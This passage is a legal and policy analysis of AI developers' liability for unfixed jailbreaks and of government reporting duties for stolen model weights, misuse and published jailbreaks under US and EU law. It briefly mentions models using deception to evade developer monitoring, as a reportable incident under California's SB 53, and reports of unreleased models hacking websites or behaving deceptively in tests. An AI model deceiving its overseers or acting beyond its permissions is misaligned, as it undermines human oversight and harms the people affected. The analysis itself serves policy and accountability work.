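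The developer would also argue that the criminal's free choice broke the causal chain between its inaction and the injury. This defence tends to fail when the risk of that crime is what made the inaction careless, as when a developer leaves a hacking jailbreak unfixed and someone uses it to hack.

One of the Florida State complaints, *Joshi v. OpenAI*, adds a claim of negligent entrustment, which applies, for example, when someone lends a car to a driver who is plainly drunk. According to Rinkerman, the complaint argues that OpenAI could have suspended or restricted the gunman's account but did not. In a jailbreak case, this theory would fit if the developer's monitoring had flagged an account for using the jailbreak and staff had left the account open.

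Civil aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it, so knowing about a jailbreak is not enough to make a developer liable. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected such a claim against Twitter, whose services Islamic State had used as any member of the public could. Judge Conway let a similar claim against Google proceed because Google had allegedly known that the technology behind Character.AI was defective and had supplied cloud services tailored to the company. A developer that offers the same chatbot to everyone seems closer to Twitter's position than to Google's.

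### What reasonable care requires

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner should have taken a precaution if its burden, B, was less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

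Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is useful to compare a precaution's burden with how much it lowers the expected harm. The figures below are invented. They cover one month and are based on an attack that would cause $50 million of harm.

| Precaution | Burden | Chance of an attack without and with it | Expected harm avoided | Does the formula require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a jailbreak nobody has reported | $5 million | 1% and 0.5% | $250,000 | No |
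| Retrain the classifier after a report, when no other model gives the same help | $2 million | 10% and 2% | $4 million | Yes |
| Retrain the classifier after a report, when other models give the same help | $2 million | 10% and 9% | $500,000 | No |
| Find and ban accounts using the reported technique, when other models give the same help | $100,000 | 10% and 9.5% | $250,000 | Yes |

A jailbreak report raises the probability of harm in the formula, because it gives the developer reason to expect an attack. It also lowers the burden of fixing the flaw, because engineers can train on a specific example instead of searching for one.

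When other models offer the same help, retraining achieves little because most attackers would switch to those models. This is a numerical version of the argument Anthropic made in June. It is a good argument, but it does not excuse a developer for doing nothing, since a cheaper measure may still be worthwhile.

The burden of a fix includes the legitimate work that the new classifier blocks. A developer could reasonably argue to a jury that a hasty fix would have stopped thousands of security teams from repairing their own software. That is a strong defence for an imperfect fix or a delay of a few weeks, though a weak one for leaving the jailbreak open for 60 days without even a temporary measure.

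In practice nobody knows these probabilities, and juries seldom do the arithmetic. The formula is least helpful for the worst harms. If a jailbreak could contribute to a $1 trillion pandemic, the $2 million retraining would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of the pandemic by more than two in a million, but no expert witness can reliably distinguish two in a million from two in a billion.

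Competitors' practices are relevant but do not settle whether a developer was negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most other tug owners did not supply radios either, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may fall short of reasonable care. Negligence law can therefore cover a class of jailbreaks that every leading developer has neglected, which FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard could not. A developer's published safety framework would also be evidence of what it considered reasonable.

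Knowing about a jailbreak makes a developer's legal position worse, so a company might prefer not to receive reports. Liability can also rest on what a careful company should have known, which partly removes this incentive. A jury would probably look unfavorably on a company that answered evidence of a universal jailbreak with an automated email, as SpaceXAI did. In federal court, a plaintiff generally cannot use repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, so developers need not worry that a late fix will be treated as an admission of fault.

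### Causation when other models offer the same help

The patient must also prove that she would probably have escaped injury if the developer had acted. If her experts persuade the jury that a fix had a 40% chance of stopping this attacker, she normally loses, because she must show that it would more likely than not have prevented her injury. She usually can't recover partial damages for the 40% chance either.

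The availability of other models therefore threatens her case more here than anywhere else. She can respond that he chose the jailbroken model, perhaps because he had tried the others and failed, or because he needed an ability that only this model had. Even delaying him could have mattered if the hospital was due to repair its own systems that week.

Much of the evidence would be in the developer's logs. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, so the records could be gone before a victim learns which model the attacker used. American courts require a developer to preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, but until then it may have no reason to keep them.

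The lawsuit that most resembles a jailbreak case is probably *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed in California in August 2025 after his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT told him he could get information it would otherwise withhold by saying he wanted it for a story. OpenAI replied that he had misused the product and that its terms forbid users to bypass its safeguards. However a court rules on this defence in *Raine*, it is much weaker against the hospital's patient, who neither agreed to OpenAI's terms nor bypassed its safeguards.

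### Free speech and Section 230

Developers have two further defences that could end a case before a jury considers any of this. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that somebody else provided. It fits poorly when the developer's own model wrote the exploit. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) notes that many of the first chatbot cases rest on theories that do not depend on Section 230.

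The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words, and Conway replied that she was not prepared to treat the words as speech "at this stage". Goldman calls this clearly wrong, since stringing words together is speech. He is probably right, but speech can still lead to liability. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended to help criminals. A developer that was merely slow to retrain a classifier does not intend this, so the precedent is much less useful to the patient.

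The issue has also arisen in the Florida State litigation, where a widow argues that the First Amendment cannot shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### Whether a hosted model is a product

Product liability could spare the patient from proving carelessness. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be responsible for a defective product even if it took care, and in most American states an injured bystander can sue as well as a buyer. But strict liability applies to products and generally not to services, and a hosted model has features of both.

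Conway treated Character.AI as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". Rinkerman lists precedents on either side. A Florida court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product after a Lyft driver hit someone, while a Connecticut court had refused to treat the video game *Mortal Kombat* as a product when a mother blamed it for her son's stabbing.

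Goldman thinks this distinction fails because nobody can describe a defect in an app without describing what the app expresses. He would limit product liability to physical goods. His objection has some force for a chatbot's personality, whose design is hard to separate from its words, but less for a safety classifier, which is separate software with a measurable failure rate.

*Bogard v. TikTok* (February 2025) may be more useful to developers. A federal magistrate judge in California dismissed parents' claims against TikTok and YouTube. According to the law firm Dechert, she held that the platforms' processes for moderating content were not subject to product liability. A classifier that blocks dangerous requests looks a lot like content moderation. The patient's lawyers would answer that TikTok was moderating other people's videos, while an AI developer is controlling what its own model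 produces.

Higher courts have yet to settle whether AI counts as a product. The National Law Review lists the question among the unresolved issues in the consolidated California lawsuits against OpenAI. In those lawsuits OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", but it has also described ChatGPT as a product, as the *Joshi* complaint notes. In October 2026 OpenAI asked the Florida court to dismiss all three shooting cases, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for criminals' use of factual information, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. Google made a similar argument about its chatbot's answers in a California suicide case, according to Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

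Social media litigation may influence the answer. In a case against Meta, a court denied the company's post-trial motion and reasoned that harm from a platform's design differs from harm from its content, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. If it does, the distinction Conway relied on will also be in doubt.

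It is also unclear when developers that sell model access to other companies are liable for those companies' products. Conway allowed a claim that Google had, in effect, made a component of Character.AI. Goldman worries that this could make any model supplier strictly liable for whatever others build with its model. The ruling is narrower, because it relied on allegations that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app, which is much more than selling API access on standard terms.

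### Design defects and warnings after sale

If the model is a product, the patient still has to show that it was defective. Many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost, a test that resembles the Hand formula. Rivals' classifiers are useful evidence because they show that such a design exists. Other states ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test is harder to apply to a bystander who has never used a chatbot, and it is unclear what anyone expects of a model whose developer openly says that jailbreaks are inevitable.

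Courts traditionally judge a design as of the day the manufacturer sold the product, so a developer could argue that the model's design was reasonable at launch, when nobody knew of this jailbreak. The counterargument is that the developer keeps control of a hosted model and supplies it anew with every request, so it was still supplying the defective version in the seventh week. No American court appears to have decided this point for an AI model.

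Some states also require manufacturers to warn people about dangers they discover after a sale. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, the duty arises when all of the following are true:

- the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk of harm
- the seller can identify the people to warn, who probably do not know of the risk
- a warning can reach those people, and they can act on it
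- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them

This fits most jailbreaks badly, because the developer cannot identify the hospital in advance and a detailed public warning would teach attackers the technique. It fits much better when a flaw endangers the developer's own customers, as a prompt injection can. The developer knows which customers use AI agents, and those customers can switch the agents off until the developer has a fix.

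Under the Restatement, a manufacturer generally has no duty to recall or repair a product after sale unless a statute or regulation imposes one. A plaintiff arguing for a duty to *fix* a jailbreak will therefore usually have a stronger case in negligence, or by arguing that a hosted model is never finally sold.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces was unclear about software, but the new one expressly covers it, including AI systems that people use over the internet. European courts will therefore not have to decide whether a hosted model is too much like a service to count as a product.

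The Directive should apply to models that developers first release in Europe after its start date. Fable 5 came out too early. A substantial modification can bring an older product under the Directive, but retraining a classifier to make a model safer is unlikely to count.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect results from a lack of software updates "necessary to maintain safety" and they had control over supplying those updates. The developer of a hosted model controls its updates completely, so it could not rely on the model having been safe at launch.

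Under the Directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The explanatory text gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. Manufacturers may defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries can restrict this defence. The defence does not help a developer that has already received a researcher's report of the jailbreak.

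These rules suit the patient's case very well, but she faces two difficulties. One is that she must still prove causation. Her burden is lighter than in America, because courts can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume causation in some technically complex cases. But if other models would have given the attacker the same help, the developer can use that fact to rebut the presumption.

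The other difficulty is that the Directive does not treat information as a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled this way in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper. The newspaper's health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could likewise argue that its jailbroken model only gave information to a criminal. The patient would reply that the defect was in the safeguard. Her reply is stronger if the model carried out part of the attack itself, because it then did more than give information.

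The Directive compensates only natural persons, so the hospital cannot recover under it. Individuals can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data they do not use professionally. A company seeking compensation for a ransomware attack has to rely on national law.

### Deception and unfairness under the FTC Act

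The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without waiting for the patient to sue. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

A company that advertised that it fixes jailbreaks quickly while ignoring reports of them would be easy to sue under this theory. Anthropic is less exposed because it has been open about the limits of its safeguards. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little. States can bring similar claims under their own laws. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated lawsuits accusing OpenAI of misleading users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety.

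A practice can be unfair whatever the company has said about it. The FTC must show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court confirmed that poor cybersecurity can be unfair in this sense. Hackers had broken into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times in two years. The court described the test as a cost-benefit analysis, much like Hand's, and thought the company could hardly claim surprise after the second attack.

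The FTC has repeatedly pursued companies that failed to fix security flaws they knew about or should have known about. It accused the router maker ASUS of failing to fix reported flaws promptly, and hackers gained access to the storage devices of more than 12,900 customers. The credit agency Equifax received a warning in March 2017 about a flaw in its web software and ordered that it be fixed within 48 hours, but nobody checked that the fix had been made. Attackers took data on about 147 million people, and Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities.

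The FTC's case against the cinema ticket seller Fandango, which settled in 2014, resembles the experience of jailbreak researchers. According to the FTC, a researcher reported a security flaw through the company's customer service page. The system misclassified the message as a password reset request, sent an automated response and marked the matter as resolved. The FTC treated the lack of a proper channel for such reports as part of the company's failure. On that reasoning, the FTC could fault a developer for having no channel for jailbreak reports, even before the developer knows of any particular jailbreak.

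However, most of these cases ended in settlements, which bind only the companies that signed them, and the victims were mostly the companies' own customers, whereas a jailbreak usually injures strangers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held a company responsible for an unfair practice even though its users had committed the fraud and the victims were not users. Neovi ran a website on which anyone could create checks, and fraudsters used it to draw money from other people's accounts. The company had continued for years with inadequate identity verification despite many complaints. A developer would be in a similar position if it left a heavily abused jailbreak open, but not if nobody had used the jailbreak.

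Two other decisions show the limits of this approach. In 2017 a federal judge dismissed an unfairness claim against D-Link, another router maker, because the FTC had not identified any consumer harmed by the alleged flaws. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonable" security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order requiring a developer to keep its model reasonably resistant to jailbreaks could fail for the same reason. The FTC would have to name specific measures, such as a reporting channel or a deadline for responding.

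The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but it can obtain an order and seek civil penalties if the company later violates that order.

### The FTC's 2026 demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

An FTC spokesperson confirmed in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over potential consumer protection violations, as part of an investigation it began that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October, a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The spokesperson added that people at other AI companies had received such demands but gave no details.

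The contents of the FTC's document requests are less certain, because *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) relies on an unnamed source for them. The source said each request ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Marketing materials would help with a deception case, and records of incidents and safeguards would help with an unfairness case, but the FTC has not said which it is considering.

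The FTC has not said whether it is asking about jailbreaks. Curi connects the investigation mainly to incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively during tests. A request for documents about safeguards could easily cover how Anthropic handled Amazon's report in June, but no one has said publicly that it does. The FTC uses these demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, and it has not accused either company of breaking the law. Anthropic has nonetheless warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

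## When unauthorised access or misuse must be reported to a government

A developer that discovers an intruder can warn other companies, notify a government and work to get the intruder out. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum calls these information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and says people often conflate them. Information sharing is continuous and mutual, and it depends on trust. An incident report goes one way, to a designated authority, after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it.

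A company can shut out an intruder, share the details with competitors or report to a government without doing the other two. In many cases, it could legally do the first two and never tell a government. The Frontier Model Forum runs an information-sharing channel for its six members, but it said in slides prepared for a US government workshop that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Whether a developer has to report depends mostly on how each law defines the event that triggers the duty.

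### The main reporting rules

Four of the rules below already impose duties. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the US rule for critical infrastructure is not final, and disclosure to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is voluntary.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Closed to public records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
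| New York's RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident", defined as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; the same 24-hour rule | Closed to public records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, for large developers only |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
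| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability in a product, or a severe incident affecting its security | A national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report later | Authorities limit circulation, but the manufacturer must inform affected users | Up to 2.5% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
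| US critical-infrastructure rule (not final) | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for ransom payments | Closed to public records requests; regulators generally cannot use reports to punish the company | No fine for silence, but CISA can issue a subpoena and go to court |
| US securities law | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the public | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material | None, though the attorney general can allow a delay | No fixed amount; the SEC can seek civil penalties |
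| US export rules | An apparent violation (disclosure is voluntary) | BIS | None for the first notice; a full account normally within 180 days | Generally confidential | None for silence as such, but disclosure reduces the penalty for the violation |

Congress ordered the critical-infrastructure rule in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), and CISA published a proposal in April 2024. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version. That version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still pending there on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

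The proposal covers an estimated 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Information technology is one of the sectors, so the proposal would probably cover a large AI developer. The final rule may be narrower, because many comments to CISA asked for a smaller scope. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), the lawyers Fein, Skeath and Leslie see hints of changes in public meetings that CISA held in June. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as saying that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the rule to existing requirements.

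### Whether access counts before anyone is hurt

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, listed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration (removal) of a frontier model's weights, if death or bodily injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk, as SB 53 narrowly defines it
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
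- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

An intrusion therefore counts only if the intruder accessed the weights and someone died or was physically injured as a result. Someone who uses a stolen password to send prompts to a hosted model probably has not accessed the weights. The statute groups access with modification and exfiltration, which suggests that "access" means access to the numbers themselves. A regulator could still argue that anyone who uses a model is using its weights.

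SB 53's 24-hour rule for emergencies applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only after someone has died or been injured. If a thief is about to use a stolen model against a hospital, the law therefore does not require the developer to warn anyone until the attack has hurt a patient.

Legislators may have left out property damage deliberately. SB 53's whistleblower protections have their own definition of a critical safety incident, which also includes access to weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property". A stolen model is arguably a loss of property in itself. But this wider definition only helps determine which employees the law protects and does not extend the developer's duty to report.

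Deception by a model is the only kind of incident on the list that must be reported even if it causes no harm. A developer must tell California if a model uses deception to evade the developer's monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer need not report that a foreign intelligence service has copied the model's weights if no harm has resulted, though the theft seems no less urgent.

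SB 53 also limits the argument Anthropic made in June, that other models could do the same. The statute excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. The exclusion doesn't cover information that is otherwise available only from a competitor's chatbot.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, adopted California's definition almost word for word but gives developers much less time to report. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), developers cannot wait for certainty, because the 72-hour deadline can start running once they have facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents these rules as protections that California lacks. They are improvements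 for incidents that have already hurt someone, but the law does not cover a theft that has not yet harmed anyone.

Earlier versions of the New York bill had much broader reporting requirements. One State Senate draft, S. 6953-A, would have required developers to report within 72 hours any theft of weights, "unauthorized use of a frontier model" or critical failure of technical controls. The incident had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 still required developers to report a stolen model within 72 hours, according to Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*. Later amendments added the injury requirement.

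The EU AI Act also defines a serious incident by its results, but it covers a wider range. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An incident that leads to one of these results indirectly also counts.

The Code of Practice, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved. The signatory must report even if it only suspects that the model led to the harm, provided that this is reasonably likely.

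Under the Code, exfiltration of weights is a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. Exfiltration includes an unauthorised person gaining access to weights in secure storage. But the Code gives precedence to the Act's definitions, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A developer that did not want to disclose a theft could argue that it had harmed nobody, so it was not a serious incident and the five-day reporting period never began.

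The Commission could answer that the weights are extremely valuable property and that losing exclusive control of them is serious harm to that property. This is the better reading, because otherwise the Code's mention of exfiltration would have very little effect. Official guidance has not settled the point. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents that covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes Article 55. For general-purpose models, the Commission has published a reporting template, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

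Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must report a vulnerability once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission, whether or not the attack hurt anyone. This duty began on 11 September 2026 and covers products that were already on the market. As with the Act's repair duty, it is uncertain whether a hosted model counts as a product and a jailbreak as a vulnerability. But the repair duty is tied to risks posed to the product, and the reporting duty has no such wording, so a developer might have to report a jailbreak that endangers only outsiders even if the Act does not require a fix.

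US securities law also covers incidents that injure nobody. It defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event that jeopardises a company's information systems or the information on them. The company must disclose the incident if a reasonable investor would consider it important. This duty applies to companies with publicly traded shares, such as Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, but generally not to privately held ones.

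### Weights stolen, with no harm yet

Suppose a large, publicly traded American developer sells its model in Europe and has signed the EU Code. In December 2026 it discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model. Nobody appears to have used them yet.

On the better reading of the Code, the developer has five days to tell the AI Office. It must also decide without unreasonable delay whether the theft is material and, if it is, disclose it publicly within four business days of deciding. The theft of a company's most valuable asset is almost certainly material. Disclosure would tip off the thief that the company knows. The US attorney general can allow a delay if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety, which it might well do when a frontier model has been stolen.

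The Cyber Resilience Act could also require a warning within 24 hours if the model is part of a product and the theft affects the product's ability to protect important data or functions. CIRCIA's reporting requirement does not yet apply, but it would probably require a report to CISA within 72 hours, because the proposed rule covers a substantial loss of confidentiality.

California law does not require the developer to report this theft, and New York's law will not require it either when it takes effect. A privately held developer might have no duty to tell any American authority unless its government contracts required it. Starks (2026) writes in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that rules close to completion would make federal contractors report breaches of certain sensitive data within 72 hours. But those rules concern the government's information, and a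 developer's weights normally belong to the developer.

A developer could close this gap for itself by promising in its published safety framework to report any theft of weights. SB 53 would make that promise binding.

### An unapproved foreign firm using a restricted model

The same developer finds that, for the past month, a foreign company has been using a model reserved for approved customers. The company signed up through a reseller under a false name. It has not taken any weights or, as far as anyone knows, harmed anyone.

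Almost none of the rules cover a firm that gets access by lying about who it is. The state laws require a report only if there is both access to the model's weights and an injury, and the AI Act requires one only if one of its listed harms occurs. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits badly because the firm did not break into anything. It would fit better if the firm had stolen an approved customer's password, but the developer could still argue that the breach was not serious. The developer would rarely need to tell investors about one improper customer.

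Export rules are the exception. If a licence requirement like the one in Lutnick's June letter applied, and using a hosted model counts as an export, the developer may have broken the rules even though the firm deceived it. The government can impose civil penalties for violations without proving that a company knew it was breaking the law. The maximum penalty is more than $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher.

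The developer has no general duty to report itself to BIS, but voluntary disclosure typically halves the starting point for a civil penalty. Under guidelines that BIS adopted in 2024, deliberately withholding a significant violation counts against the developer. If no licence requirement applied, the developer may have nothing to disclose, and the government might never learn that the firm had used the model.

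### A state hacking group using ordinary accounts

Hackers working for a foreign government pay for ordinary accounts and use the model to break into a dozen companies. The developer works out who they are and bans them.

The Code gives the developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, and such breaches include cyberattacks to which the model contributed directly or indirectly. The deadline is two days if an attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. If every attack failed, the incident is only a "near miss", which the Code does not require the developer to report separately. It is unclear whether the AI Office is entitled to a report when none of the victims is in Europe.

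If hackers use a model to spy on a dozen companies but never gain access to its weights, American law generally does not require the developer to report it. Spying on this scale is unlikely to kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes cyberattacks that people direct. The developer's own systems are intact, so it has no incident of its own to report under securities law or CIRCIA.

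The victims may also have to report an attack. Publicly traded companies must disclose a material break-in, and operators of critical infrastructure will have to tell CISA once the rule is in force. But victims will seldom know which AI model the attackers used or who else they attacked, while the developer may have that information in its logs.

### A universal jailbreak published online

Somebody posts a working universal jailbreak for the model on social media. The developer has no evidence that anyone has used it to cause harm.

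None of the rules clearly requires a report. Under the Code, the jailbreak would be a near miss at most, and the Code calls for data on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident. The Cyber Resilience Act does not yet require a report, because publishing a vulnerability is different from exploiting it, but anyone may report a vulnerability voluntarily under the Act. The rejected New York draft might have covered this event as a critical failure of technical controls.

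The AI Office could still find out indirectly. A signatory that updates its safety framework because of a serious jailbreak must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. But the update might come long after the jailbreak and doesn't have to describe it.

The reporting duties change once attackers use the jailbreak. If a ransomware gang uses it to break into a company, the developer has five days to report the break-in under the Code and perhaps only 24 hours under the Cyber Resilience Act. Both periods start when the developer becomes aware of the break-in, which favours a company that does not look hard for misuse. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to check police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents.

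### The case for wider duties

If a duty to report starts only when someone is hurt, the report comes too late to prevent that injury. This matters most for stolen model weights, because the developer can't get them back. A warning is most useful between the theft and the first attack, when officials could search for the thief and tell hospitals and power companies to speed up their software repairs.

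Legislators have accepted this reasoning in principle. SB 53's findings call timely reporting essential for informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", which is hard to reconcile with a definition of reportable incidents that mostly requires someone to have been hurt already. The European Commission likewise says that one purpose of the AI Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems is to detect risks early.

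Governments could also find patterns that no single company can see. Hackers banned by one developer can open accounts with another the next day, and each developer will think it has dealt with a small problem. Mascellino reports that when CISA redesigned its voluntary reporting form in November, it said better data would help it connect activity that otherwise looks like separate incidents. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that what one organization detects helps protect others.

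The Frontier Model Forum's channel partly serves this purpose, but SpaceXAI is not a member, and in May the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. Because the channel is voluntary, a company can also leave out whatever would embarrass it most.

### The case against

Wider duties could produce far more reports than anyone can read. If every unauthorised use counted as an incident, the distillation campaign Anthropic described could by itself generate about 24,000 reports, one for each fraudulent account. The Code lets signatories combine similar incidents, which would help, but an agency would still receive a steady flow of reports about stolen passwords and false names. For this reason, the Forum would leave near misses and other minor events to voluntary sharing.

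This objection is a good one against a duty to report every unauthorised use. It is weak against a duty to report stolen weights, because confirmed thefts are so rare that an agency could handle the reports even if companies have concealed several.

The Forum also warns that reports will be unreliable if short deadlines force companies to explain the cause before they have finished investigating. Existing laws mostly avoid this problem. The Code requires only basic facts in the first report, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California and New York let developers amend their reports. The Forum's stronger point is that an agency that can receive reports may not be able to act on them. California's reports go to an emergency management office, which can pass them to the federal government but has no obvious means of recovering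 stolen weights.

Leaks are a more serious problem for jailbreaks, because a government database of jailbreaks that still work would be very useful to people who want to misuse the models. Both states exempt reports from public records requests, but that does not protect them from hackers. Limiting the detail in each report matters more. SB 53 requires little beyond the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The Code's final report must include the inputs that led to the harmful output and how anyone got around the safeguards, which could amount to a copy of the jailbreak. A regulator could ask for those details separately, after the developer has fixed the flaw.

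CalMatters (2025) reports that California will share incident reports with legislators and the governor but not the public, and even those copies may be redacted to protect trade secrets. The public will mostly have to rely on the anonymised yearly summary, which may be nearly empty if few incidents meet the definition.

Companies also worry that a report will incriminate them by giving a regulator or a victim's lawyer a dated record of what they knew. In the negligence case over the hospital attack, such a record could be the patient's best evidence. American corporations cannot invoke the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. Under New York's law, the office that receives reports must consider passing them to the attorney general, who can sue developers for breaking the same law.

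European law gives companies limited protection when they report. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the facts in it may still point to a breach. CIRCIA offers much stronger protection, since it generally keeps reports out of both lawsuits and regulators' enforcement cases. Another federal law, from 2015, protects companies from liability when they voluntarily share information about cyber threats. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* reports that it expired in October 2025 and that Congress revived it for only a few months. Geller's *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (2026) reports that in November 2026 business groups were urging Congress to renew it for ten years, citing AI threats as a reason.

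These objections are much stronger for some of the four events than for others. Requiring developers to report stolen weights when they discover the theft would produce few reports, and those reports need not reveal how to bypass any safeguard. If the law included protections like CIRCIA's, companies would also have less reason to fear that their reports would be used against them. The case for requiring reports of successful attacks by state hackers is nearly as strong, though developers would need some latitude because they often cannot be sure who is behind an account. Requiring developers to report every published jailbreak would be much harder to justify, because there are so many and most do little harm.

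## What developers have disclosed about misuse and unauthorised access

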